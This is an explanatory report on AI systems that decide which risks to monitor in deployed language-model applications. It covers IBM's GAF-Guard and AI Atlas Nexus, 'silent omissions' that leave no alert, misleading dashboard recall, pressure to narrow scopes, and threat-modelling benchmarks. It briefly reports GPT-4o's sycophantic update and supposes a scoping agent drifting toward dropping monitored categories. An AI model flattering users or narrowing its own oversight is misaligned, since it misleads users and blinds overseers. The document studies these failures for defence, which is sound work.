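# Failure modes when an AI system decides the scope of its own risk monitoring

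## What does it mean for an AI system to choose which risks it monitors?

Organisations that run applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI agents, often check the messages going in and out for problems such as abusive language, leaked personal data, invented facts, or attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. People have usually decided beforehand which problems to look for. Since about 2024, some governance tools have used an LLM to write at least the first draft of the list of risks to monitor, based on a short description of the application's purpose.

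In the *scoping step*, an AI system called the *scoping agent* decides which categories of risk to monitor in a deployed application, called the *monitored system*. The chosen categories are the *scope*. The scoping agent learns what the application does from a *use-case description*, which is often a few sentences long. The scoping agent and the monitored system are normally separate programs, even when both use the same kind of model.

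### How monitoring works after deployment

Monitoring in the broad sense covers much more than harmful messages. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and based on three workshops and 87 papers, divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Much of this monitoring requires surveys, audits or long-term tracking. The scoping step discussed here mostly governs a narrower activity, the automatic checking of traffic by detectors.

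A *detector* is a model or rule that checks traffic for one risk category. Cloudera's *Guardrail categories* lists text-pattern filters, which need no language model, as well as custom Python functions and a second large language model (LLM) that scores content against a set of criteria. The last is an example of *LLM-as-judge*, in which an LLM grades or classifies text in place of a human rater. A separate program, the orchestrator, typically connects the detectors to the model that generates the answers, as in Open Data Hub's *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails*.

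Granite Guardian, a family of detector models from IBM, shows what such a component can do. Padhi and colleagues (2024) trained the models on human annotations and synthetic data to recognise harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and several kinds of hallucination. *Granite Guardian* reports an AUC of 0.871 on harmful-content benchmarks and 0.854 on hallucination benchmarks. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models judge text against built-in criteria and, according to IBM, criteria supplied by the user, but they give no verdict on a criterion that nobody has switched on.

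The risks a system can choose to monitor usually come from a *risk taxonomy*, a fixed list of named risk categories. The most relevant one here is IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), which groups risks by origin into input, inference, output and non-technical risks, and then into dimensions such as fairness or robustness. Each entry has a description, a reason for concern and, where one exists, a public example. The MIT AI Risk Repository, also widely used, combines a review of earlier frameworks with a database and its own taxonomy. It also includes risks that do not originate in the AI system.

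### GAF-Guard from description to alert

*GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system of this kind, built at IBM Research Europe, in which one orchestrator coordinates a chain of software agents. Suppose the application is a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms against their history and gives advice, an example IBM researchers use in related papers.

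The user types in that description, and a first agent uses it to fill in a questionnaire about matters such as the AI's task and intended users. This agent runs on IBM's Granite 3.2 model with 8 billion parameters. The default questions come from AIRO, a structured vocabulary for AI risk based on the proposed EU AI Act and international risk-management standards. Users can write their own questions and supply worked examples of reasoning for the model to imitate.

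A second agent, running on the same model, then identifies risks from the answers. It receives the description with the questions and answers in sequence, and lists the risks that seem to follow from each combination. The orchestrator pools these lists, so the proposed scope is their union over every triple (*d*, *q*, *a*), where *d* is the description, *q* a question and *a* its answer. A single answer is enough to add a risk, but a risk that no question touches on is added only if the description itself suggests it.

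The system then shows the user the answers and the risk list, and the user can change either. If the user corrects only the answers, the second agent runs again and produces a new list.

A 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian model then checks both the users' prompts and the chatbot's replies for the identified risks. A drift monitor runs alongside it and judges whether incoming prompts still belong to the described use. One version of this monitor generates examples of relevant and irrelevant prompts from the description and classifies live prompts by comparing them with these examples. A patient who asks the medical chatbot for tax advice should trigger the drift monitor, but it can't replace a missing risk detector, because an ordinary medical question that receives a dangerous answer is still on topic and should not trigger it.

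When either monitor fires, an incident agent notifies the user. Otherwise, the orchestrator receives the message that the model is "operating within normal parameters". This message covers only the risks on the list and the topic of the prompts. A relevant risk missing from the list is a *silent omission*, because no detector runs for it and so no alert can reveal the gap. Tirupathi and colleagues tested the drift monitor and the consistency of the workflow, but not the completeness of the risk lists. They acknowledge that the system has no theoretical guarantee of detecting all potential risks, and say this could be a problem when there is no human feedback.

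A scope can contain a risk for which no detector exists, because many entries in a general taxonomy describe things that no check on messages could find. The AI Risk Atlas, for example, includes job losses, uncertain origins of training data and poor documentation, all of which call for some action by the organisation. IBM's software also lets users choose Granite Guardian's own list of risks as the taxonomy. That matches the scope to the detectors but limits it to what one detector family already covers.

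### Which risks, how much traffic, how good a detector

"Our AI is monitored" may mean that the organisation looks for many kinds of harm, that it inspects a large part of the traffic, or that its detectors are accurate. These can vary independently, so a strong result on one is no evidence about the others. Rao and colleagues likewise list scope, cadence and methods as separate open questions. One of their workshop participants complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

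Two measures keep the first and last of these apart. *Scope recall* is the share of the truly relevant risks that the scope contains. If *R* is the set of relevant risks and *S* the scope, it equals |*S* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|. *Detection recall* is the share of harmful events within the scope that the detectors catch, measured here on the traffic they inspect. Scope recall counts categories and detection recall counts events, so multiplying one by the other gives nothing meaningful. The overall catch rate depends on how much harm falls into the categories that the scope covers:

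share of harmful events caught = *w* × *t* × *d*

Here *w* is the share of harmful events in categories within the scope, *t* is the share of traffic inspected, and *d* is the detection recall. The formula assumes that the inspected traffic is a fair sample and that no detector fires on a risk it was not built for.

In a hypothetical deployment, ten risks are relevant and the monitoring scope includes eight of them, so scope recall is 0.8. The two missing risks account for 30% of harmful events. If the organisation inspects every message and its detectors catch 90% of harmful events within the scope, it catches 0.7 × 1 × 0.9, or 63%, of all harmful events, while any test of the detectors shows a 90% catch rate. If it inspects only half the traffic, the overall figure falls to about 32%. Perfect detectors on all the traffic would catch 70%. If the two missing risks accounted for only 1% of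 harmful events, scope recall would still be 0.8, but leaving them out would barely reduce the share caught.

Scope recall presupposes a correct list of relevant risks, a weakness that detection recall shares to a lesser degree. *LITMUS* (2026), a proposal for documenting the evidence behind each pairing of a use with a risk, disputes that such a list exists as a matter of fact. Equally informed experts can legitimately disagree about whether a risk applies, because the judgment involves values as well as evidence. Any figure for scope recall is therefore relative to a particular reference list. The measure can still be useful, since few people would defend a medical chatbot with no check on false medical claims, but small differences in it may reflect the reference list more than the scoping agent.

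### Why anyone delegates the choice

The need to choose which risks to monitor is fairly new. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, point out that developers used to build one AI model per problem, such as approving a loan or reading a scan, so governing the model meant governing the problem. This is no longer true of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind current applications, because one model can serve any number of purposes. A tendency to produce false summaries matters little when someone summarises a film review for personal use, but it is serious when the text is a legal contract. Invented content may not matter at all in a brainstorming session for fiction.

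The relevant risks have to be worked out for each use of an AI system, from lists that Piorkowski and colleagues say range from a "top ten" to dozens or thousands of entries. Doing this by hand is slow. Piorkowski and colleagues asked a panel of five researchers, each with five to nine years of experience, under what conditions a risk should count as potentially relevant. The panel produced fourteen conditions for just five risks, and the team then had to turn these into questions that product owners and data scientists could answer. Piorkowski and colleagues also think it unlikely that any one member of an organisation will know every risk and when it applies.

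Organisations still select risks by hand. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) advises them to compile their own list of relevant risks from established frameworks and consider how each would show up in practice. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, includes a worked example for a research assistant. It goes through a catalogue of risks, giving each one scores out of five, written reasons and a verdict of relevant or not relevant. The rejected risks stay in the document, so a reader can challenge their exclusion, whereas a tool that returns only the selected risks gives a reviewer less information to check.

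IBM developed the idea of having a language model do this work in the Usage Governance Advisor, the direct predecessor of GAF-Guard. In *Usage Governance Advisor*, Daly, Rooney and colleagues (2024) argued that there are so many kinds of risk that it is "untenable to run all evaluations for all use cases". They also argued that some checks would be pointless. Checking for toxic language is important for a system that writes free text, but excessive for an LLM that only extracts names and dates from documents. Their tool fills in a compliance questionnaire from the use-case description, prompts the user to confirm the AI task, and uses an LLM-as-judge to link answers to risks and decide whether an answer raises or lowers each one. It rates severity as high, medium or low, then recommends models, tests and safeguards. Live monitoring was left for future work, and GAF-Guard later added it.

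Daly and colleagues also tested how well a model answers the questionnaire, using 42 artificial use-case descriptions with answers checked by people. With worked examples, an 8-billion-parameter Granite model got 81% of yes-or-no questions and 73% of multiple-choice questions right, against 60% and 40% without examples. When the user could pick from a few suggested answers, the multiple-choice figure rose to 91.5%. Models available by late 2026 are far stronger and would probably do better, but the results still show that errors can start in the questionnaire. For example, a wrong "no" to the question about whether the context includes personal information weakens the case for every privacy risk downstream.

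The cost argument may be weaker for monitoring than for testing. Daly and colleagues were writing about benchmark evaluations before deployment, where each new risk can require whole test suites. A live detector may be a small model or a text pattern, and running a dozen of them on all traffic may be affordable. Cost matters more when the taxonomy has hundreds of entries, traffic is heavy, or each detector is a large model. False alarms are a separate reason to be selective, since every additional detector adds some and staff have to read them.

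### What current tools do, and who has the last word

IBM has since gathered this work into an open-source library, first called Risk Atlas Nexus and now AI Atlas Nexus. As of spring 2026, its latest release on PyPI, the Python package index, was dated 23 April. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus* describes it as a collection of taxonomies, including the IBM, MIT and NIST lists and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, with proposed mappings between them and functions for finding the risks in a use case. An extension derives robustness tests from the use-case description and runs them on systems. The library can therefore carry out the scoping step, while demonstration projects built on it do the kind of live monitoring that GAF-Guard does.

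The scoping function documented in IBM's *Risk identification* takes a use-case description, a language model and the name of a taxonomy, and returns a list of risks. By default the model's output determines the number of risks, but a developer can set a cap, and several of the documentation's examples set it at five. One of those examples also lists twelve risks in a sample answer for a medical triage chatbot. If those twelve were the relevant ones, a cap of five would limit scope recall to 5/12, or about 42%. The sample answer omits hallucination, although the AI Risk Atlas has an entry for it. IBM may have meant the answer only to show the format, but the stated purpose of such examples is for the language model to learn from them.

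The same library also assigns a legal risk class under the EU AI Act. In Salwala's demonstration in *Risk categorization*, it classifies a tool that helps customer-support agents with claims, described in one sentence, as "Limited or Low Risk", and a system that grades students and assesses them for loans as "High Risk". Before classifying the first, the model expands the user's sentence into a fuller description that adds sentiment analysis and chatbot integration, so the classification rests partly on features the user didn't mention.

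In most of these tools, a person makes the final decision. In *Risk Atlas Nexus*, Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe an interactive process in which an LLM makes the first assessment of risks and users review it. Their online demonstration lets users choose both the judge model and the taxonomy. IBM's commercial product, watsonx.governance, places a risk-identification questionnaire within a review and approval process, and staff can attach risks manually. Piorkowski and colleagues expect humans to help determine which risks matter, at least in the near term. Their framework flags only "potential" risks, which reviewers accept or reject.

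Comparable products outside IBM are harder to find, and the closest one is for security testing. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) introduces an agent that connects to a customer's AI application and helps build a profile of its industry, uses and technical make-up, so that the product's simulated attacks find more relevant weaknesses. Here too, an AI system's interpretation of the context shapes what gets examined, but the result is a set of tests rather than live detectors.

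In the limiting case, full delegation, a scope goes into operation without anyone reading it. Existing tools make this easy to do. The AI Atlas Nexus function returns its list of risks to whatever program called it, and a developer can feed that list straight into detectors. Bagehorn and colleagues regard human oversight as essential for compliance and auditing, but they also write that identifying risks and setting up safeguards can be largely automated, with human sign-off "only when necessary". They expect agents to run governance pipelines in real time, from identifying relevant risks to online monitoring. GAF-Guard, whose four authors all worked on the Atlas, is an early version of such a pipeline and still includes human review.

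## Why does a risk left out of the scope leave no trace?

A detector leaves records whether it works well or badly. Suppose the medical triage chatbot has a detector for abusive language. When the detector fires, staff see an alert and can mark it as a false alarm if the message was harmless. When it misses an abusive message, the log still holds the message with a negative verdict, so an auditor who reads a sample can find and count the mistake. A risk outside the scope produces none of these records. If the chatbot gives a patient a dangerous answer in an unmonitored category, the log has no verdict for that category and the error statistics don't include the miss, so the weekly report is the same whether there were fifty such answers or none.

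*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system for checking the traffic of AI agents. For every interaction, the system logs the decision, the boundary it evaluated, the policy version, the delay and the outcome, all of which concern checks that ran. *Persona Guardrail* also warns that the shares of allowed and blocked messages are not estimates of error rates, because those require examples with known labels. But labelled examples help only with the categories that someone asked the labellers to look for, and a team will normally take those categories from the scope.

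A risk left out of the scope leaves no trace in the monitoring system, but evidence of it may exist elsewhere. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which people, rather than an AI system, had chosen the checks. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The automated tests before release "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company learned of the problem within days from user feedback and internal signals, and withdrew the update.

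These tests were done before release, not during live use, but their good results had the same weakness as an all-clear from a monitor. They gave no information about behaviour that no test covered. ChatGPT also has an enormous number of users who can notice a change in tone. A hospital chatbot with a few hundred patients a week would generate far fewer complaints, and a patient who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

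### Five places where a risk can drop out

A risk can drop out of monitoring at several stages between the taxonomy and the running detector, and new risks can arise after launch. The triage chatbot case includes an example of each.

The taxonomy may have no category for the risk. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 patient cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. In borderline cases, a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms raised the share of altered recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of the altered answers stayed within clinically acceptable limits, but a hospital might still want to know when a relative's reassurance changes the advice. A general taxonomy with headings for toxic language, privacy and invented facts could easily have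 no category for this, and a scoping agent restricted to those headings would be unable to select it.

In other cases the category exists but the scoping agent doesn't propose it. Suppose the taxonomy includes failure to respond properly to suicidal users, but the agent leaves it out because the use-case description mentions only symptoms and medical history. Patients will still raise the subject. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in only 4 of 14 test cases about suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no lab results and in none of the 16 when the prompt included normal results. Without a detector for missing crisis messages, the hospital would get no alert when the banner failed to appear.

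A scoping agent that searches for evidence can also leave out a real risk because it finds too little support for it. *LITMUS* breaks the claim that a risk applies to a use into smaller claims, looks for sources on each, and accepts the risk if more than half of them have support. It classes a claim as non-supporting whether the sources contradict it or there is too little evidence, so a new hazard that nobody has written about gets the same verdict as one that research has ruled out. In one test, based on the closure of Zillow's home-buying division after inaccurate price predictions, the search found papers on accurate house-price models and *LITMUS* rejected the risk that had materialised. Its developers do not claim that it lists every risk, and they recommend using it alongside experts who anticipate new hazards.

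A risk can also be dropped after it reaches the draft list. If the agent ranks unsafe medication advice sixth, the cap of five in IBM's examples would remove it. Or a reviewer might delete it because they believe the chatbot's disclaimer is enough. This kind of omission at least leaves a record if the organisation documents the risks it judged inapplicable, as Bagehorn and colleagues suggest, but the live monitor would look the same either way.

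Sometimes the scope includes the right risk, but no detector fits it. Under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, is an obvious risk to monitor in a triage chatbot. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 respiratory questions to three models in July 2026. Among the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. IBM trained its detector Granite Guardian on criteria that cover harmful content, faithfulness to retrieved documents and errors in tool calls, but not urgency. An answer can therefore be faithful to its documents and still advise a patient with respiratory failure to wait until the next day to see a doctor.

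Users can write their own criterion, though IBM says that custom definitions "require testing". A detector for under-triage would also have to judge urgency, the task that the much larger chatbots sometimes got wrong. Language can create a similar gap. IBM has trained and tested the detector only on English, so a hospital can't assume that a category it monitors for English-speaking patients has the same protection in Polish. In these cases the risk is in the scope and scope recall counts it as covered, so it isn't strictly a silent omission, but the operator still gets either no alert or an unreliable one.

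Finally, a risk may become relevant after the scoping agent has rightly left it out. At launch the triage chatbot only writes text, so nobody needs a detector for faulty tool calls. Six months later the hospital lets it book appointments, and it can send a patient to the wrong clinic or invent a booking reference. Granite Guardian has a criterion for such errors, but that criterion stays off until someone revises the scope. The drift monitor would not fire either, because patients' messages are still about their symptoms. Use can also change without any new feature. OpenAI wrote that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

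### What the dashboard shows

In the earlier hypothetical deployment, the scope includes eight of ten relevant risks, and the detectors inspect all traffic and catch 90% of harmful events within the scope. For 1,000 harmful events, the table compares the dashboard figure, which is based on labelled tests of the detectors, with true recall, the share of all harmful events caught.

| Share of events caused by the two missing risks | Caught | Missed inside the scope | Missed outside the scope | Dashboard | True recall |
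|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 99 | 10 | 90% | 89% |
| 20% (all ten risks equally frequent) | 720 | 80 | 200 | 90% | 72% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 500 | 90% | 45% |

As the risks left out of the scope become more important, the number of alerts falls from 891 to 450, and an auditor who checks the detectors' work finds 50 misses instead of 99. The deployment with the worst gap therefore looks like the safest of the three to anyone reading the reports.

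Relying on the dashboard figure can also lead a team to choose the wrong improvements. In the bottom row, true recall is 45%. If engineers raise the detectors' recall from 90% to 99%, the dashboard figure rises nine points, but true recall rises only to 49.5%. Suppose they instead add a detector that catches half of the events caused by one of the missing risks, and that this risk causes a quarter of all harmful events. The system now catches 575 events out of 1,000, so true recall rises to 57.5%. But the dashboard figure drops from 90% to about 77%, because the scope now contains 750 events, including 125 that the new detector misses. A manager who judges the team by the dashboard would think the more useful change had made the system worse, and could restore the 90% by switching the new detector off.

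### What GAF-Guard's evaluation measured

Developers usually evaluate a scoping tool before they release it, and a good evaluation could in principle find missing risks. Tirupathi and colleagues evaluated GAF-Guard's whole workflow on ten trajectories, all for handling customer complaints. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agents' tasks, from identifying the business domain and generating risks to monitoring. The researchers used an LLM to compare GAF-Guard's output with reference trajectories they had prepared by hand. They then applied a measure from τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, that estimates the chance that a system succeeds in all of several repeated runs.

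The average score was 0.96, and the repeated-run measure fell from 0.92 for one run to 0.87 for three. These figures measure agreement with the references and consistency between runs, so omitting a risk doesn't lower them if every run omits it and the person who wrote the reference overlooked it too. A fuller reference list could have exposed some omissions, but each trajectory's score also covers tasks other than listing risks, and Tirupathi and colleagues don't separately report the share of relevant risks found. They also used a fixed set of models and leave a comparison across models to future work. They acknowledge that the system lacks a theoretical guarantee, and the experiment therefore doesn't provide an empirical substitute for one.

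Reference lists written by people are also incomplete. To show how much risks depend on context, Tirupathi and colleagues compared three industry studies of generative AI in software development: one by the consultancy McKinsey, one by the Mindforge consortium in Singapore, and one by UK Finance with Accenture. The studies agree on most risks, including data leakage and copyright infringement. Only the Mindforge list has a separate entry for hallucination, and only the UK Finance list includes environmental impact. The other two studies may have treated hallucination as part of poor performance. Still, a reader would have to compare the McKinsey list with the others to notice that anything was missing.

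Experience may never correct a bad scope. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) examines a similar problem in models that learn the outcome of a decision only when the decision is positive. A bank, for instance, finds out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it grants the loan. In the paper's proof, one type of applicant makes up a tenth of the population and shares no features with the rest. These applicants deserve loans by a small margin, but the bank's first estimate rests on noisy data and may put them just below the cutoff. The bank then stops lending to them, gathers no more data about them, and never corrects the estimate. Its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds of lending, no matter how much it learns about everyone else.

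A scoping agent that revises its scope by reading past alerts would face a similar problem, because a category without a detector produces no alerts, and the agent could easily take that as a sign that the risk is rare. The comparison is loose. Jiang and colleagues analysed statistical models that decide on individual cases, and risk categories overlap more than the applicants in their proof do. Granite Guardian's general criterion for harmful content, for example, may catch some events from a missing category. The remedy Jiang and colleagues propose carries over more easily. Their algorithm accepts borderline cases when it is uncertain, partly to learn from them. For a scope, this would mean running detectors for risks of doubtful relevance, which would cause more false alarms.

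### Why scopes tend to get narrower

A detector for an irrelevant risk is easy to notice because every alert it raises is false. If the triage chatbot handles 10,000 messages a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, staff receive about 100 false alerts daily and will soon ask why. A detector for a relevant but rare risk can also raise mostly false alerts. If ten messages a day are harmful and the detector catches nine, staff receive those nine real alerts and about 100 false ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the same problem in computer security, describes low base rates as a primary driver of alert fatigue. Even a very accurate classifier produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare.

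The sensible response is to weigh missed errors against false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this for LLMs that check other work, where the designers can choose whether to show the checker a detailed record of how the work was done. The record cut the rate of missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. For 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that raises the combined number of missed errors and false alarms from 202 to 300. Showing the record is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

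For a triage chatbot, a missed emergency may well be much worse than a wasted minute of a nurse's time, but weighing the two requires the rates of both misses and false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* could calculate both because it was known which items were flawed. A team adjusting a scope can count its false alarms, but it has no figure for harmful events in the categories it left out. The team can easily treat that unknown figure as zero, which makes removing a noisy detector always look like an improvement.

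Computer security has a long record of this pressure's effects. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alarm. They added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The counts come from an automated method that agreed fairly well with one person's hand labelling, and its known blind spots mostly lead it to understate the narrowing.

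Dhananjeyan and U found no detectable sign that maintainers are more careful with a rule that provides the only cover for some attack technique, although only 71 of the exclusions they could compare were on such rules. They suggest this is because people review a rule when it fires, so an exclusion removes the signal that would have prompted someone to reconsider it. Someone is also responsible for adding an exclusion when the noise appears, but removing one requires finding out why it was added and whether that reason still holds.

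People maintained these rules, and the exclusions narrowed individual rules rather than deleting whole categories, so the figures can't be used to predict how fast an AI-chosen scope would shrink. Removing a category would, if anything, silence more of the signal than a single exclusion does. A scoping agent doesn't get tired of alerts as an analyst does, but if its developers score it on false alarms, or pass on staff complaints about noisy detectors when it revises the scope, it has many reasons to remove a category and hardly any to restore one.

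## How many relevant risks do models miss when tested?

Operators can't count silent omissions in a running system, but experimenters can count them in a test by describing a system to a model, asking what could go wrong, and comparing the reply with an existing list of right answers. Few researchers have tested the scoping step itself this way. The nearest evidence comes from threat modelling, in which security analysts study a software design and list the ways someone could attack it. LLM-based tools now draft such lists, and in tests the share of expected entries they missed has ranged from none to more than half. That share depends on who wrote the expected answers and what counted as a match, as well as on the model.

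### Known flaws as an answer key

Some programmers write insecure applications on purpose so that others can practise finding the flaws. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) checked threat modeling results against the known flaws in two of these applications. VulnBank, a mock banking application with an AI customer-support feature, has 63, and AzureGoat, a mock cloud system, has 7.

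The researchers compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, with the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool. ThreMoLIA gives GPT-5 a system's design documents and published catalogues of attacks, some of them specific to AI, then uses a language model to check the threats GPT-5 lists. The Microsoft tool has no language model and derives threats from a diagram by fixed rules. Neither tool received the list of flaws. An expert marked a flaw as covered if at least one threat on a tool's list described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable. Because GPT-5's output varies, the researchers ran ThreMoLIA three times in each configuration and pooled the results. The table shows the figures for VulnBank.

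| Tool and input | Flaws covered | Flaws missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreMoLIA, data flow diagram only | 46 | 17 | 73.0% |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | 54 | 9 | 85.7% |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 | 11 | 82.5% |
| ThreMoLIA, the two documented lists merged | 58 | 5 | 92.1% |
| Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool | 35 | 28 | 55.6% |

On AzureGoat, ThreMoLIA covered all seven flaws and Microsoft's tool covered four. On VulnBank, Microsoft's tool found every flaw in session management and browser-side code, which are long-known problems, but missed all ten in the AI customer-support feature. A tool that works from fixed rules can't list a kind of threat its rules don't include. ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all ten.

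Extra documentation didn't consistently help. If the merged list covers exactly the flaws that either list covers, then 48 flaws appear in both, 6 only in the list made with less documentation, and 4 only in the list made with more. Merging the lists raised the total because each covered flaws that the other didn't.

A scoping agent usually works from a few sentences, so the closest comparison is the diagram-only result, in which 17 of 63 flaws were missed. Even that diagram probably gives a model more information about the system than most use-case descriptions do. The flaws may also be easier to find than the risks of a new deployment. They are planted for teaching, so many are well-known types, and both applications may have been in GPT-5's training data. Adamov and colleagues renamed the applications to make them harder to recognise, but a model could still recognise a familiar design.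 On the other hand, a scoping agent with a taxonomy may have an easier task than ThreMoLIA, which had to produce its own list, because the agent can check the entries one by one. When *LITMUS* gave an open-weight OpenAI model single named risks, the model missed only 1 of 200.

### Coverage ignores false positives

Adamov and colleagues define coverage as

coverage = *V*<sub>covered</sub> / *V*<sub>known</sub>

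where *V*<sub>known</sub> is the number of known flaws in the application and *V*<sub>covered</sub> the number that at least one listed threat describes. This is scope recall with known flaws in place of relevant risks. Nothing in the formula counts wrong or useless entries, so a tool that printed every attack in every catalogue would score 100%.

The researchers leave out false positives because a threat that matches no planted flaw may still be valid, and there is no upper limit on how many valid threats an analyst could think of. They also rely on ThreMoLIA's checking step to remove invented threats, and leave precision to a later paper. This is defensible for threat modelling, since a reader can skip an unhelpful entry in a minute. But it means the comparison doesn't show whether ThreMoLIA found more flaws than Microsoft's tool because it reasoned better or because it listed more threats.

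Each irrelevant category in a scope can add false alerts for as long as the monitoring runs. Suppose a taxonomy has 24 categories, 8 of which are relevant to the medical triage chatbot. One scoping agent selects all 24, and another selects 6 of the relevant ones and 1 irrelevant one. The first has a scope recall of 100% and the second 75%. Precision, the share of selected categories that are relevant, is 33% for the first and 86% for the second. If each detector wrongly flags about 100 messages a day, as in the earlier example, the first agent's 16 irrelevant detectors add about 1,600 false alerts a day, while the second agent's one adds about 100. The first agent would still rank higher if recall were the only measure. A test of a scoping agent therefore has to report the scope's length or precision along with its recall.

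### When a partial match counts

Every test of this kind needs a rule for deciding whether two differently worded entries describe the same risk. Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026) show how much this rule can matter in *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*. They took an existing threat model from a public library run by OWASP, a software security non-profit, and hid its 11 threats and 6 risks. An LLM-based pipeline received the rest, including the system's architecture, users, data flows and assumptions, and produced 12 threats and 12 risks.

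Of the 11 hidden threats, the pipeline's list fully covered 5 and partly covered 6. Coverage is 45% (5/11) if only full matches count, 73% (8/11) if partial matches get half credit, and 100% if any match counts. For the 6 hidden risks, the corresponding figures are 67%, 83% and 100%. The number of missed threats therefore ranges from 0 to 6, depending on how partial matches are counted.

One of the partial matches involved the control plane, the part of a system that manages the rest. The pipeline had split the risk of a compromised control plane into narrower problems, such as privilege escalation and tampering with audit logs. Grynets and colleagues see this as a weakness in framing more than in recall, which is probably right for a human reader but less clear for monitoring. If every detector checks for one of the narrower problems, an attack on the control plane by another route may trigger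 none of them, and the strict figure would then be more accurate. Choosing risks from a fixed taxonomy makes the comparison easier because both lists use the same names, but someone still has to decide whether a particular harm belongs under a particular name.

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six LLM-based tools with four human-written reference lists, which represented the work of threat modellers from novices to experts. The threat models covered two applications with biometric authentication, which identifies users by physical features such as their faces. Entries were matched using a language model trained to compare the meaning of sentences. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but their relative performance was low, especially on expert-level threats.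 Differences in prompting explained about as much of the gap between tools as differences in the reasoning ability of the underlying models.

This result is much less favourable than ThreMoLIA's, but the tests differ in almost every respect, so the gap is hard to explain exactly. An expert's list can include unusual threats specific to one design, which a collection of teaching flaws is less likely to contain. Automatic matching may also reject a good paraphrase that a human marker would accept. The weakness at expert level still matters for a scoping agent, because if a tool finds the risks a novice would name but misses those that take experience to spot, a reviewer without that experience will think the list is complete.

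A match doesn't guarantee that an entry is useful either. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, a set of workshop slides by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, points out that evaluations of these tools rely mostly on precision and recall. In one example, a "threat" from an LLM-based tool was really standard advice to log all successful and failed login attempts. The slides propose that a useful description identifies the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system. Entries in a scope need to be useful in a similar way, since one called "security threats" may match an answer key but doesn't show which detector to run.

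### Tests of rating and labelling

Two other experiments are relevant to AI risk assessment but don't measure how many risks models miss, because the researchers supplied the risks and the models only had to judge them.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared risk ratings from 50 security and IT professionals with ratings from five models, among them ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each read a company's business partner's answers to 18 questions based on the CIS Controls, a widely used security checklist, and rated the risk in each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). Each model did this five times. The models' average rating was 1.94, and the professionals' was 3.60. Senior staff and specialists averaged 3.87, and the other professionals averaged 3.12. For example, the partner said that its inventory covered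 about 98% of its assets. The professionals rated the risk in that answer 3.7 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 0.6 to 1.8.

Although the models gave lower ratings, they ranked the answers much as the professionals did, with a correlation of 0.81. Whether the lower ratings would lead to omissions depends on how a tool uses them. A tool that keeps every item with an average rating of at least 3 would keep 17 of the 18 items using the professionals' averages, but only 3 using the models'. If it instead kept the five highest-rated items, it would select the same five with either group's ratings. A scoping agent that scores each risk and applies a fixed threshold could therefore omit many risks even if it ranks them well.

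Pinto and colleagues treat the professionals' average as the standard and may be too quick to conclude that the models underestimate risk. The researchers wrote the partner's answers to be mostly reassuring, as such answers tend to be in practice, so a low rating isn't obviously wrong. The professionals' ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points. The models differed too, and ChatGPT 5's average of 2.92 was not significantly different from that of the less senior professionals.

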